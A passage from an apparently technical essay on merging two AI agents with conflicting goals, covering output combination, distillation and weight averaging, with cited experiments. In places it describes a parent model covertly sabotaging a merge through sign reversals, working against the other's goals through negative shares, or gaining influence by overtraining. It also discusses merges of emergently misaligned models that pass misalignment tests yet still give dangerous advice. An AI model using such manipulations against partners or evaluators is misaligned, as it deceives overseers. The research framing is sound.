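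Both parent models have to run for every token, so the merged agent uses as much compute as the two together, and either parent can stop it by withdrawing. Shares in the formula can be negative, so with access to B's probabilities, A could build an agent that works against B's goals, and B could do the same to A. Shi and colleagues tried a combination with a share of 5 for a model trained to give better responses and −4 for one trained to be safer. The harmlessness score fell to −14.88, from −8.26 for the first model alone.

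Combining the models token by token is also only an approximation. The exact result applies to complete responses, and there are too many of those to sum over. In an example adapted from Kurennoy and colleagues, A and B choose a supplier and then an order size. Each picks supplier X with probability 3/8 and supplier Y with probability 5/8. With X, each is equally likely to pick a large order or a small one. With Y, A picks a large order 90% of the time and B picks a small one 90% of the time.

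For complete plans, the geometric mean is 3/8 × 1/2 = 0.1875 for each order from X and 5/8 × √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.1875 for each order from Y. The exact policy therefore picks Y half the time. A program that chooses the supplier first uses only the parents' shared preference for Y, so it picks Y 5/8 of the time and reaches the dispute over order size more often than the exact policy does.

Kurennoy and colleagues study a correction in which the program writes several complete candidate responses, records how much the parents disagreed along each one, and favours those with less disagreement. They tried it on maths problems, with one parent trained for accuracy and the other for brevity. Using three candidates per problem raised accuracy by about one percentage point and shortened the responses by 11 to 26 tokens, but each answer took 16–20% longer to generate. The number of candidates needed for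 a close match can also grow exponentially with the length of the response.

Agents that run businesses face a larger version of this problem. The reward in the formula scores a single response, but A and B care about what happens to their warehouses over months. Suppose A likes to buy surplus stock to sell at a discount, and B never gives discounts. The merged agent might buy the stock because A's preference is stronger on that decision, then refuse to discount it because B's is stronger on the next. A and B may both end up worse off than if the agent had followed either plan throughout, even though each decision looks like a fair compromise.

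### How closely combinations match direct training

Shi and colleagues tested their method in 2024 on models that are weak by present standards. They trained copies of Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model, separately for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, then combined their outputs in equal shares. The overall reward was 12.8% higher than for a network made by averaging the copies' weights. Training a model directly on a combined reward worked better for balancing harmlessness against humour, but that training must be repeated for every new set of shares.

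They also combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter general models. With 75% of the weight on the coding model, the combination beat it at coding (45.1 to 41.7) and maths (44 to 33). With equal weights, the coding score dropped to 22.0, below that of any of the three models alone. These models had no common starting point, so the exact result didn't apply, and the combination could do worse than every model in it.

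Hamidieh and colleagues tested whether combinations of separately trained models behave like models trained directly on weighted sums of the rewards, which is the comparison that matters most for a merger. Most of the models had only 0.6 billion parameters. When the rewards came from models that score responses, the combinations achieved between 78% and 108% of the improvement in reward that direct training did. On maths problems, where one parent model was trained for correct answers and the other on response length, the combinations came within 1.3 percentage points of the directly trained models' accuracy and 15 tokens of their average length. The best single parent differed from the directly trained models by up to 10 percentage points or 88 tokens.

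The results were worse for parents trained on fixed pairs of responses, with one response in each pair marked as better. After an adjustment for strength, their combinations could match the reward of direct training, but their behaviour was closer than the untrained starting model's to that of the directly trained model in only 13 of 32 cases. A and B should therefore be wary of judging a merged agent by its scores alone.

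The adjustment was necessary because two common training methods discard the scale of the reward. One divides rewards by how much they vary among responses to the same prompt, and the other uses only which response was preferred. Parents trained in these ways move about equally far from the starting model whether the original rewards were large or small. Multiplying a parent's rewards by ten therefore doesn't increase its influence, but these methods also remove information about the strength of each parent's preferences, which is needed for a weighted average.

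### Training one network to match the combination

If A and B eventually want a successor that doesn't depend on either of them, they can create one by distillation, in which a student network learns to match the probabilities of one or more teachers. The obvious method is to fine-tune the student on responses from both teachers. Alternatively, the student can write the responses, and the teachers can provide the probability they would have given each token.

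Di, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, show that these two methods aim at different policies. Learning from the parents' responses leads to the plain average, because the student has to cover everything that either parent would say. Learning from its own responses leads to the geometric mean. There the student minimises

*w* · KL(*p*, *p*A) + (1 − *w*) · KL(*p*, *p*B) = KL(*p*, *p**) + a constant

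where KL(*p*, *q*) is the average of log[*p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*)] over the student's responses and *p** is the rescaled geometric mean. The right side is smallest when *p* equals *p**. In the four-option case, the first method would produce a successor that takes the compromise 12% of the time, and the second one that takes it 71% of the time.

One drawback of the geometric mean is that a parent with a small share can nearly veto a response by giving it a low enough probability. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that no agent can veto an outcome under a plain average. In one setup from Di and colleagues, a teacher with 90% of the weight assigns a probability of 99% to the correct one of ten answers. By their formula, the other teacher would need to give that answer a probability of around 10⁻¹⁸ to lower its combined probability to 50%.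 That is extremely low for a single choice but ordinary for a paragraph, whose probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

Long responses can also favour vagueness. In another example, the main teacher gives the right first token a probability of 99% and then strongly favours particular continuations. After the wrong first token, it gives all continuations equal probability. The second teacher, with 10% of the weight, gives all tokens equal probability throughout. By the same formula, the wrong first token becomes more likely than the right one once responses reach about 70 tokens, because so many continuations are equally acceptable after it. A successor trained this way might steer towards topics on which its parents had no strong preferences.

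AI developers now routinely distill several teacher models into one student, mostly to combine skills. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) comes closer to combining values. It describes training one expert for reasoning and agent work and another for helpfulness, safety and conversation, then distilling both into one student. But the type of task determined which expert was the teacher, so training never required a compromise between the two on the same prompt.

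*Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) reports that four distillation methods reached nearly the same accuracy, although training on the student's own responses took 15 to 23 times as many GPU-hours as fine-tuning on the teachers' responses. This is consistent with the theory because each task had only one teacher, and with one teacher the plain average and the geometric mean are identical. Parents who disagree about the same decision can't simply fine-tune the student on their separate responses. They could, however, run their models jointly to write compromise responses and fine-tune the student on those.

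Teachers can interfere with each other even when their tasks are separate. Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *USA*, found that students trained on a mixture of maths and science did worse at each subject than students trained on that subject alone.

In *Distill What You Trust*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had three teachers, specialised in maths, code and following instructions, guide the same response. The student closed about 94% of the gap between its initial score and the specialists' scores when each prompt went to its own specialist, but only 54% when all three teachers had equal weight on every prompt. It closed 91.5% when teachers got more weight on tokens where they had moved unusually far from the starting model. A and B might like this last rule, since it would give more say to whichever parent had the stronger view of a decision. It also divides each teacher's distance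 from the starting model by that teacher's own average, so a parent couldn't gain influence by being extreme about everything.

*Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proposes raising a token's probability when every teacher gives it more than the student does, and lowering it when every teacher gives it less. When the teachers conflict, the student follows the specialist in that subject, provided that this doesn't hurt what it has learned from the others. In the four-option case, a student that begins with equal probabilities gives option 4, the compromise, a probability of 0.25. Both parents, acting as teachers, give it 0.117, so the rule would lower it. If neither parent counts as the specialist, the rule would leave options 1 and 2 alone because the parents disagree about them. The student would then end up near the plain average, choosing between the two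 favourites with nearly equal probability.

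## Why averaging weights is not averaging goals

Distillation gives A and B a single network, but only after a training run. Weight averaging takes nothing but arithmetic. If θA and θB are the lists of the parents' weights and *w* is A's share, the weights of the new network are

θ = *w* · θA + (1 − *w*) · θB

The merged network is the same size as one parent and takes no more compute to run. In *Model Merging*, Crisostomi (2026) studies two cases of combining weights: networks trained on the same task from different starting weights, and copies of one model fine-tuned for different tasks. A and B don't fit either case well, because they face the same decisions but want different outcomes.

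The formula looks like Dai's weighted average of utility functions, but it averages a different kind of thing. The argument that it won't generally combine the parents' goals has three premises:

- Two networks can behave identically and have very different weights, so averaging can destroy behaviour that both parents share.
- Behaviour doesn't change in proportion to the weights, so a network halfway between two parents needn't behave in a way that is halfway between them.
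- Averaging includes no step that compares outcomes by both parents' standards, so nothing directs it to a compromise.

Together, these points mean that A and B have no guarantee of getting the compromise they agreed on. Averaging can still work, and it provably does for one kind of parent.

### One behaviour, many sets of weights

The smallest network that shows the problem has two weights, *a* and *b*, and computes

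*y* = *a* · *b* · *x*

Let *x* be a rise in the price of some stock and *y* an order to buy it, or to sell it if *y* is negative. A parent with weights (1, 1) buys one unit for every unit of price rise. A parent with weights (−1, −1) does the same, because the weights are multiplied together and the minus signs cancel. Averaging the two parents' weights gives (0, 0), an agent that never trades, even though both parents trade identically.

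Real networks can store the same behaviour in many more ways. Suppose one neuron in A responds to late deliveries and the next one to damaged goods. Swapping the two neurons, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what A does. If B has the same neurons in the opposite order, averaging produces two neurons that each respond half to lateness and half to damage, so the network can no longer tell the two problems apart. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the number of such reorderings at about 10³⁴⁹⁸ for a small network with three layers of 512 neurons. A network's ordering depends on the random numbers its training started from.

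Two minus signs can also cancel out in attention layers, the parts of a language model that score how relevant each earlier word is. The scores depend on the product of two tables of weights, so reversing every sign in both tables leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. But averaging the original and the reversed copy equally gives zeros in both tables, so the layer treats every earlier word as equally relevant.

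A parent could do this on purpose. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a T5 language model, one for relevance and one for factual accuracy. Averaging their weights worked about as well as combining their outputs, but it did noticeably worse once the researchers reversed these signs in the last two layers of one copy. B couldn't detect this by testing A's behaviour, but it could by comparing A's weights with those of the model they both started from.

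### Matching the neurons first

The natural response is to line up the two networks before averaging them. Ainsworth and colleagues describe three ways to reorder B's neurons to match A's without changing B's behaviour. The first runs both networks on the same inputs and pairs neurons that respond alike. The second pairs neurons with similar weights, which needs no data and usually takes a few seconds to a few minutes. The third learns an ordering by repeatedly testing the averaged network. It gives the best results but takes the most computation.

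Matching worked well in some of their experiments. Averaging independently trained networks without matching badly damaged performance. With matching, networks that read handwritten digits could be averaged without hurting performance. The same was true for networks that classify small photographs, but only if they were much wider than the standard design. On ImageNet, a larger and more varied collection of photographs, matching removed 67% of the damage.

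In networks with more than two layers, no known method can efficiently find the best ordering by comparing weights, so in practice engineers settle for a good one. When matching fails, it is unclear whether no suitable ordering exists or the search missed it. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed a pair of networks that no reordering can reconcile, though they think ordinary training tends to avoid such pairs.

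Reordering is often not enough for transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues add two steps in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025). They compare attention layers by the products of their weight tables, which makes sign reversals irrelevant, and they rotate the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next. They could then average independently trained GPT-2 models with little or no loss. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) describes a general pattern in which averaging typically fails on raw weights but often succeeds once engineers allow for symmetries.

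To merge three or more parents, Ainsworth and colleagues match each network to the average of the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that this average may be a poor network, and proposes merging the parents in pairs instead.

Matching answers the first premise well when the parents have learned the same thing, as the GPT-2 models had. Ainsworth and colleagues also tried it on two networks with different training data, one trained mostly on the first 50 of 100 categories of photograph and the other mostly on the last 50. On the full set of categories, the matched average had a lower loss (the error score that training minimises) than either parent, but not a higher accuracy, and it did worse than running both parents together. Both networks, though, were trained to do the same thing, which was to label every photograph correctly. Matching can't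 settle a difference in what two networks were trained to achieve, because it only undoes accidental differences in how they store what they have learned.

### Halfway between two goals

Now suppose the parents are (1, 1) and (1, −1). When the price rises, the first buys and the second sells. Their average is (1, 0), which does neither. The second parent would behave identically if written as (−1, 1), but the average would then be (0, 1), which also never trades. Averaging the weights therefore produces an agent that stays out of the market, whether that is a sensible compromise or the one thing that ruins both parents.

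This average gives the exact midpoint of the two parents' orders, but averaging weights doesn't always do so. For example, an agent with weights (3, 1) buys three units, and one with weights (1, −1) sells one. The midpoint of their orders is to buy one unit, but their average weights are (2, 0), which again produce no trade. This happens because a network multiplies each layer's weights by the results of the layer before, so a weight's effect depends on other weights.

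Researchers check for this by walking along the straight line between two networks. Let L(θ) be the loss of a network with weights θ. The barrier between A and B is the largest value, for any *t* between 0 and 1, of

L((1 − *t*) · θA + *t* · θB) − [(1 − *t*) · L(θA) + *t* · L(θB)]

If the barrier is close to zero, the networks are linearly connected, which means that performance doesn't collapse anywhere on the line.

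A shared starting model makes this much more likely. Two copies of one model begin with their neurons in the same order and with the same signs, and fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a little. Ainsworth and colleagues cite exceptions, reported by Juneja and others, in which fine-tuned models were not linearly connected.

Linear connection is a weak standard for a merger, though. In the four-option case, A's own policy is worth 1 to A and B's policy is worth −1 to A, so the bracket in the formula corresponds to a value of 0 at the midpoint. The same holds for B. A merged agent that tosses a coin between options 1 and 2 meets that standard for both parents, and so does one that always takes option 3. Both agents therefore have a barrier of zero at the midpoint, even though they miss option 4.

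### Networks that work by different mechanisms

Parents with different goals will probably pay attention to different things. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) studied how such differences affect the line between two networks' weights. They call two networks mechanistically similar if their performance withstands the same kinds of changes to the input. One image classifier might recognise a boat by its shape and another by the water behind it. Changing the background would reduce only the second classifier's accuracy, so the two are mechanistically dissimilar, even if they score equally well on ordinary photographs.

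To get clear examples, Lubana and colleagues added a small box to photographs, whose position gave away the right answer. Networks trained on these photographs relied on the box, while networks trained without boxes ignored it. Performance collapsed on the straight line between a network of each kind, even after neuron matching. The researchers found simple curved paths along which performance held up, and they proved that some continuous path that preserves performance always exists if the networks have enough neurons.

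A curved path would not help A and B much. Engineers have to train on examples to find one, and the path depends on which examples they use, so A and B would again have to choose training data for a successor. Networks at different points on the path also responded differently when the researchers altered the photographs, so A and B would still have to choose a point.

The paper's best-known claim is a conjecture that if two networks can't be linearly connected, even after allowing for symmetries, they must use different mechanisms. A and B would care more about the converse, that different mechanisms prevent linear connection, and the paper's main theorem is closer to that. It shows that if two networks with a single hidden layer, trained on artificial data, rely on features of different complexity, no reordering of neurons will linearly connect them. The proof assumes, following earlier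 work, that training settles on the simplest feature that predicts the answer.

Networks that work differently don't always have a high barrier between them. If two purely linear models both fit a dataset perfectly, so does any average of them, even if they use different features. Lubana and colleagues also accept that networks relying on different features of equal complexity could be connected in theory, though they doubt that this happens in practice. So while a high barrier is a sign that A and B work differently, a low barrier doesn't show that they work alike, let alone that they have the same goals.

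Another of their results makes a shared starting model look less reassuring. They took networks that had learned to rely on the box and fine-tuned them on photographs without boxes. When training changed the weights in small or moderate steps, the new network usually stayed linearly connected to the old one and kept using the box. In one test, a fine-tuned network labelled 98% of photographs correctly when the boxes were in the right places and 24% when they were in random places. Networks fine-tuned in large steps lost both the linear connection and the reliance on the box.

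Averaging the weights of two parent models may work smoothly because fine-tuning changed little in either of them. The average would then also keep any habits they inherited from the starting model, including ones that neither would have accepted in a negotiation.

### No step that looks for a compromise

Suppose the two-weight network now chooses among the four options. With *x* fixed at 1, an output of 1 means option 1, −1 means option 2, 0 means option 3 and 2 means option 4. Parents (1, 1) and (1, −1) pick their favourites, options 1 and 2. The averaged network outputs 0, so it picks option 3, which is worth nothing to either parent.

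If the designer had assigned 0 to option 4 and 2 to option 3, averaging the same parents with the same weights would have selected the best compromise, but only because of how the options were labelled. Training a successor on the parents' weighted scores, by contrast, favours option 4 whatever number it is assigned.

A defender of averaging could reply that nobody needs to compare the options again if the parents' weights already reflect how much each parent likes each option. The probabilities of well-trained parents do contain this information, which is why multiplying the probabilities works. Since the weights produce the probabilities, averaging the weights might preserve the information too.

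### When only the final layer differs

The defender is right when A and B differ only in their last step. That step usually multiplies a list of numbers, computed by the earlier layers, by a table of weights to give a logit for each possible next piece of text. If the earlier layers are identical, both tables are multiplied by the same numbers, so averaging the tables exactly averages the parents' logits. Shi and colleagues note that this is equivalent to their method of combining outputs, so it adds the parents' rewards under the same conditions as that method.

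In the four-option case, with the training penalty used earlier, A's logits are 4, −4, 0 and 2, and B's are −4, 4, 0 and 2. Their averages are 0, 0, 0 and 2. The merged network therefore picks option 4 about 71% of the time, the same rate we got from the geometric mean of the parents' probabilities.

The two-weight parents (1, 1) and (1, −1) also differ only in their last weight, but the exception doesn't apply to them. It requires a separate score for every option, and their single output indicates only a first choice, with no information about second choices.

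It also requires parents that were fine-tuned only in the last layer, whereas fine-tuning normally changes many layers. The last layer can only reweight features that the starting model already computes, so training it alone may not be enough to teach a model everything A cares about.

### When the parents differ in more than one layer

Shi and colleagues proved that for some networks and rewards, no average of the parents' weights, in any proportions, gives the best policy for a weighted sum of the rewards. This holds with the usual KL penalty and with most of the alternatives. Supporters of weight averaging had assumed that some average would always give the best policy.

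The proof for the KL penalty uses a two-layer network and three parents, each rewarded for a different response. As in the two-weight network, each logit is the product of a first-layer weight and a second-layer weight. Averaging shrinks both weights, so a parent that makes up half of the average contributes only a quarter of its logits.

The same construction works for the four-option case. Suppose A's logits depend on one hidden neuron and B's on another. In an equal average, each neuron is half as active and its outgoing weights are half as large. The merged logits are 0, 0, 0 and 1, while the best policy's logits are 0, 0, 0 and 2.

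| | Options 1, 2 and 3 (each) | Option 4 | Expected value to each parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents differ only in the final layer | 0.096 | 0.711 | 0.36 |
| Parents differ in both layers | 0.175 | 0.475 | 0.24 |

No other proportions would match the best policy better, since any unequal mixture favours option 1 or option 2. Still, averaging has partly worked, because the averaged network picks the compromise 48% of the time, far more often than either parent does.

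Neuron matching would repair this example. If we reorder B's neurons so that both parents use the same neuron, the parents differ only in their final layer and the average is exact. The same repair works on the example in the proof, but the repair depends on the network facing only one situation.

Suppose instead that A's neuron responds to late deliveries and B's responds to damaged goods. When a delivery is late but undamaged, B is indifferent among the four options, so the best policy for equal shares favors A's preferences and picks option 1 about 66% of the time. If an engineer matches the two neurons and averages them, the merged neuron responds at half strength to lateness and passes on both parents' preferences. The network then picks option 4 in 48% of cases and option 1 in only 17%, as if B also had preferences about late deliveries. If the engineer averages the weights without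 matching the neurons, the network picks option 1 in 47% of cases. No reordering of the neurons or choice of proportions gives the best policy in every situation, because the parents respond to different things.

The theorem shows that such failures exist, but not how common they are or how much a typical pair of parents would lose. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that averaging had given competitive results in earlier experiments. They also warn that even when some average of the parents is the best policy, its proportions may differ from the agreed shares. If A and B settle on 55 to 45, the best network under that deal might be a 70 to 30 mixture, and they could find that out only by testing.

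### How far fine-tuning stays near a straight line

Averaging weights would also come close to combining rewards if fine-tuning changed the weights only slightly. A short enough piece of any smooth curve is nearly straight, so small changes to the weights change the logits almost proportionally, and averaging the weights nearly averages the logits.

Ordinary fine-tuning seems to leave this range quickly. Outside it, the same weight change can have opposite effects on different models. In the two-weight network, the starting model has weights (1, 1) and buys one unit. A's training changes the first weight, giving (−1, 1), which sells one unit. B's training changes the second weight, giving (1, 2), which buys two. Adding B's change to A gives (−1, 2), so A sells two units instead of one.

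Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Watch Where You Linearize*, found much the same in real networks. They fine-tuned copies of a vision model for six different tasks, then added a fifth of one copy's weight changes to another copy. Before each addition, they used the slope of the outputs with respect to the weights to forecast how the outputs would change. They scored each forecast by how well its direction matched the actual change, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means unrelated. Forecasts using slopes from the copy receiving the change averaged 0.95, while those using slopes from the shared starting model averaged 0.12. Most of this difference arose within the first few dozen steps of fine-tuning. In small trials with language models, the starting model's slopes gave better forecasts than in the vision tests, but still worse ones than the receiving copy's slopes.

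Even the better forecast became less reliable over the full distance to a merged model, with its score falling to between 0.67 and 0.79. Measuring the slope at two points along the way raised the score to at least 0.96. A and B could use such forecasts to screen possible mixtures before building them, but the forecasts only predict what the merged network would output. A and B would still have to judge whether they liked those outputs.

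Parents that planned to merge could instead be trained so that their outputs stay exactly linear in their weights. Averaging their weights would then average their logits, as it does when only the final layer differs. This training reduces ability somewhat, lowering accuracy by several percentage points on Hidekel and Raviv's six tasks.

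## What experiments on weight averaging have found

Weight averaging often works better in practice than one would expect from the theoretical objections. The best-known evidence is *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tuned copies of one model on different rewards and then averaged their weights. The averaged network was often about as good as one trained directly on a mixture of the rewards.

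### Rewarded soups

In this method, an engineer fine-tunes one copy of the same pretrained model for each reward. The engineer then averages the copies' weights in several proportions, tests the results on a few examples and keeps the one the user likes best. With two rewards, two training runs are enough to try any split. A and B might like this because they could put off bargaining over their shares until they had seen what each split produces.

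Rame and colleagues state two working hypotheses. The first is that linear connection holds for rewards, so on each reward the averaged network scores at least as high as the weighted average of its parents' scores. The second is that the averaged networks form a Pareto front, meaning that no network from the same kind of training could beat one of them on one reward without doing worse on another. In the four-option case, a coin toss between options 1 and 2 would satisfy the first hypothesis but fail the second, because option 4 is better for both parents.

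The main language test was summarisation with LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023. One reward favoured complete summaries and the other favoured summaries that stick to the facts of the original. The researchers compared the curve of averaged networks with the curve of networks trained directly on mixed rewards. They used hypervolume, which here means the area between a curve and an ideal point, so lower is better. Direct training did better on news articles, scoring 0.340 against 0.367 for averaging. Averaging did slightly better on Reddit posts, at 1.176 against 1.186.

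Averaged networks also scored better than an agent that picks one of its parents at random for each response. That agent's scores fall exactly on the straight line between the parents' scores, and the averaged networks scored above that line. In one published example, the networks summarised a story about vigilantes in Malawi. The first parent wrote a detailed sentence that hit the length limit before it ended. The second wrote "Malawi vigilante violence has caused widespread panic and death." A network with weights 40% of the way from the first parent's to the second's finished its sentence and gave the number of deaths, which neither parent had included. This is only one example, but the summary is a plausible compromise between the parents' responses.

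The results held up on several other tasks, though many of these involved little conflict. For the chat assistant and for technical questions, all the reward models judged whether an answer was adequate, and they differed mainly in how their developers had built them. The tests with more conflict had mixed results:

- Two simulated humanoids learned to walk, one rewarded only for speed and the other also penalised for forceful movements. Averages of the two struck a reasonable balance, but a network trained directly on the midpoint reward did slightly better.
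- Three networks learned to locate small, medium or large objects in pictures. Their equal average did about as well as the model they had all started from, so averaging roughly cancelled the training. Direct training on all three sizes did no better.
- Image generators trained on two similar measures of beauty averaged very well, even beating direct training. Performance got worse when the researchers added a third reward that conflicted with image quality.

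The walkers are the closest of these to A and B, since A values speed and B wants to avoid losses.

### The conditions for success

Rame and colleagues say the main condition for averaging to work is that the parents start from the same model, which keeps their weights close together. Doubling the training length did no harm in the two tasks where they tried it. They found that averaging had its largest advantage over direct training when the rewards were similar, and they concede that it would probably do less well with fully antagonistic rewards. Parents that want to merge their values are likely to be closer to the antagonistic case.

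Their mathematical support relies on a strong simplification. In the simplest version, a parent's reward falls with the square of the distance from that parent's weights:

*R*A(θ) = *R*A(θA) − ηA · ‖θ − θA‖²

Here ηA measures how steeply A's reward falls, and B has a matching formula. A network halfway to B is half as far from A as B is, so A loses only a quarter of what it would lose by accepting B outright, and the same holds for B. Under this formula, averaging always avoids three quarters of that loss for each parent, which would make almost any merger attractive. But in the four-option case an average can land on option 3, where each parent has lost half. A and B need to find out whether a good compromise lies between them, and the formula assumes that one does.

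Even under the formula, the best proportions can differ from the agreed shares, because the best average weights each parent by its share times how steeply its reward falls. If A and B have equal shares but A's reward falls four times as steeply, A's weights should make up 80% of the average. For image captions, using the agreed shares directly was close to the best choice, so the difference may matter little when the rewards are on similar scales.

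The second hypothesis is also hard to test, because nobody knows the true Pareto front for a real task. If averaging matches direct training, that shows only that it is as good as another imperfect method. In the captioning experiments, adding a directly trained network to the average improved the front, so the original averages had not been the best available. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) uses artificial data where the front is known, and reports that existing methods consistently fail to reach it. The paper lists rewarded soups among the methods too limited to recover the whole front.

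*Swiss-Knife* (2026) compares several methods for balancing quality, safety and honesty. Rewarded soups had five settings on the best front of trade-offs found, one more than the method the paper proposes. However, its results were by far the least evenly spaced of the methods compared. So if A bargained its share up from 50% to 55%, the merged agent might hardly change or might jump to a noticeably different balance.

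### Removing the disagreements before training

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict more sharply than the two summary rewards. Developers often train for them on preference pairs, in which one of two responses is marked as better. *VC-Soup* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that in a large proportion of a widely used collection of about 160,000 such pairs, the more helpful response was also the more harmful one. The researchers suspected that training on these conflicting pairs pulls the parents' weights in incompatible directions.

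Their remedy is to remove most of those pairs first. For each pair, reward models measure how much better the preferred response is by each value, on a common scale. If the gaps are *g*₁ for helpfulness and *g*₂ for harmlessness, the pair's consistency is

(*g*₁ + *g*₂) / (√2 · √[*g*₁² + *g*₂²])

This score is 1 when the preferred response is better by the same amount on both values, and 0 when it is better on one and worse on the other by the same amount. A response that is 2 units more helpful and 1 unit more harmful scores 0.32. The researchers kept only pairs scoring at least 0.7, in effect those where both values favour the same response. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B separately for each value and averaged the weights of the resulting models.

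| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −0.269 | −0.518 |
| Helpfulness parent, all pairs | 2.371 | −2.555 |
| Harmlessness parent, all pairs | −1.619 | 1.115 |
| Average of these two parents | 1.624 | −0.010 |
| Helpfulness parent, filtered pairs | 2.095 | 0.116 |
| Harmlessness parent, filtered pairs | 1.248 | 0.710 |
| Average of the filtered parents | 2.199 | 0.568 |

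The unfiltered average is better than Xu and colleagues suggest. They say that it fails on harmlessness, but a random choice between the same two parents would be much less helpful at the same level of harmlessness. The average scores −0.010 on harmlessness and 1.624 on helpfulness. Picking the harmlessness parent often enough to match that harmlessness score would lower helpfulness to about −0.40.

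Filtering improved both scores further, but most of the improvement came before any averaging. Filtering narrowed the gap between the two parents from 3.99 points to 0.85 on helpfulness and from 3.67 to 0.59 on harmlessness. The filtered helpfulness parent had already lost most of its harmful behaviour and only a little helpfulness, so averaging had much less to reconcile. The researchers also report that the range of available trade-offs shrinks as the filter gets stricter.

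Filtering removes the conflict by discarding the pairs the parents disagree about, which also discards information about how much each parent cared. In the four-option case, A and B can compare the options in six pairs. They disagree about five of them, so only the preference for option 4 over option 3 passes the filter. Training both parents on that preference would make the merged agent more likely to choose option 4, the compromise, which is the right answer here. In the earlier variant where option 4 is worth only 0.1 to each parent, options 1 and 2 have the higher average value, but the filter keeps the same pair and both parents would receive the same training.

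For A and B, filtering mostly removes the conflict, so they have reason to ask what happens in the cases they left out. The experiment offers some reassurance, because Xu and colleagues chose their 200 test prompts at random. The tests therefore presumably included prompts on which the two values conflict, and the merged model still did well by both measures. It may have learned from the uncontroversial pairs that a response can often be both helpful and harmless, but people designed those two values to be compatible most of the time. No response to the $40,000 offer for surplus stock can satisfy both A's and B's values, because the successor must either accept the offer or let it lapse.

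### Traits that both parents have, and traits that only one has

Rewards measure what developers were training for, but models also pick up unintended traits. Zhou and Rodolà (2026, *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*) examined what happens to these traits when two models are merged. Their results are probably the most informative so far about merging values, because a model's goals may also be a by-product of its rewards.

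Zhou and Rodolà used models that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical advice or risky financial advice. Such models become broadly misaligned, giving harmful answers to general questions such as what they would do as ruler of the world. The medical and financial models therefore shared an unintended trait despite their different training. Zhou and Rodolà merged each model with a partner in various proportions and recorded how much of the trait remained. For the medical model, the table compares a partner that shared the trait with a harmless one trained on an unrelated task.

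| Partner's share of the merge | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, partner has the trait | 89% | 91% | 83% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, partner lacks it | 78% | 62% | 37% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, partner has the trait | 92% | 86% | 88% | 83% | 92% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, partner lacks it | 77% | 45% | 19% | 5% | 1% | 0% |

When both parents had the trait, the merged model kept between 83% and 96% of it at every proportion tested. When only one parent had it, an equal merge kept about 1%, and a merge that took 60% of its weights from that parent kept 5% or 10%. If influence were proportional to shares, these merges would have kept 50% and 60%. Some of this shortfall may come from the scoring, which counts an answer as misaligned only if its score falls below a cut-off.

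If goals behave like this trait, averaging would preserve what A and B already agree on and erase much of what each wanted separately. That is a poor result for two parents who are merging because they disagree. Shares would also be hard to interpret, because a parent whose share fell modestly could lose nearly all of its influence on some matter.

Merging weakened the behaviour that the developers had deliberately trained less than it weakened the broad misalignment. When the harmless partner made up 40% of the Qwen merge, the medical model kept 37% of its tendency to give bad medical advice but only 10% of its broad misalignment. Across four models and seven proportions, the trained behaviour survived significantly better in 22 of 28 comparisons and significantly worse in none. A merged model can therefore pass a test for general misalignment and still give dangerous medical advice.

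In most of these trials, Zhou and Rodolà first scaled the partner's weight changes to match the size of the other model's. Without that step, a 10% share for one harmless partner was enough to remove both the trained behaviour and the broad misalignment. The size of a parent's weight changes can evidently matter as much as its nominal share. As with output combination, a parent might gain influence by training itself harder before the merger.

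Their other experiment tested an ability that appears only when one model learns two tasks together. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. One parent oracle had learned to classify activations, and the other had learned to answer questions about hidden instructions. A third oracle had learned both tasks. None had been trained to find a secret word that another model was trained to conceal, but the jointly trained oracle found it 23.7% of the time. The parents found it at most 9.5% of the time, and the merged oracles between 6.2% and 12.6%.

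The researchers traced this to the weights. In Qwen3-8B, the best possible mixture of the parents' weight changes reproduced only 37% of the joint oracle's change, measured by squared size. A model given only the rest of that change, which no mixing proportions could supply, found no secret words. But as the researchers gradually added this missing part to the best mixture, the score rose almost linearly from 9.7% to 23.7%.

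Some compromises may be like this. An agent that learns A's and B's goals together might discover plans that use B's caution to make A's speed possible, and averaging two agents that learned separately might never produce those plans. But this is an inference from an ability to find secret words, and in *Rewarded soups*, averaging sometimes produced better summaries than a mixture of the parents' own.

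Zhou and Rodolà merged only adapters, not whole networks. Adapters are small sets of extra weights that engineers train while leaving the original model frozen. A language model judged the answers, and its judgments agreed fairly well with those of a second model and one human. The larger uncertainty is whether a goal would behave like broad misalignment when merged. Broad misalignment is a disposition that affects many kinds of answer, so it resembles a goal more than arithmetic skill does. But the tests scored single answers and didn't show the models pursuing anything over time.

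### Merging agents

A and B act over many steps, and a small mistake can ruin everything that follows. Several papers from 2026 merged models trained for tasks like this, and their results seem at first to conflict on whether reinforcement learning makes merging harder or easier.

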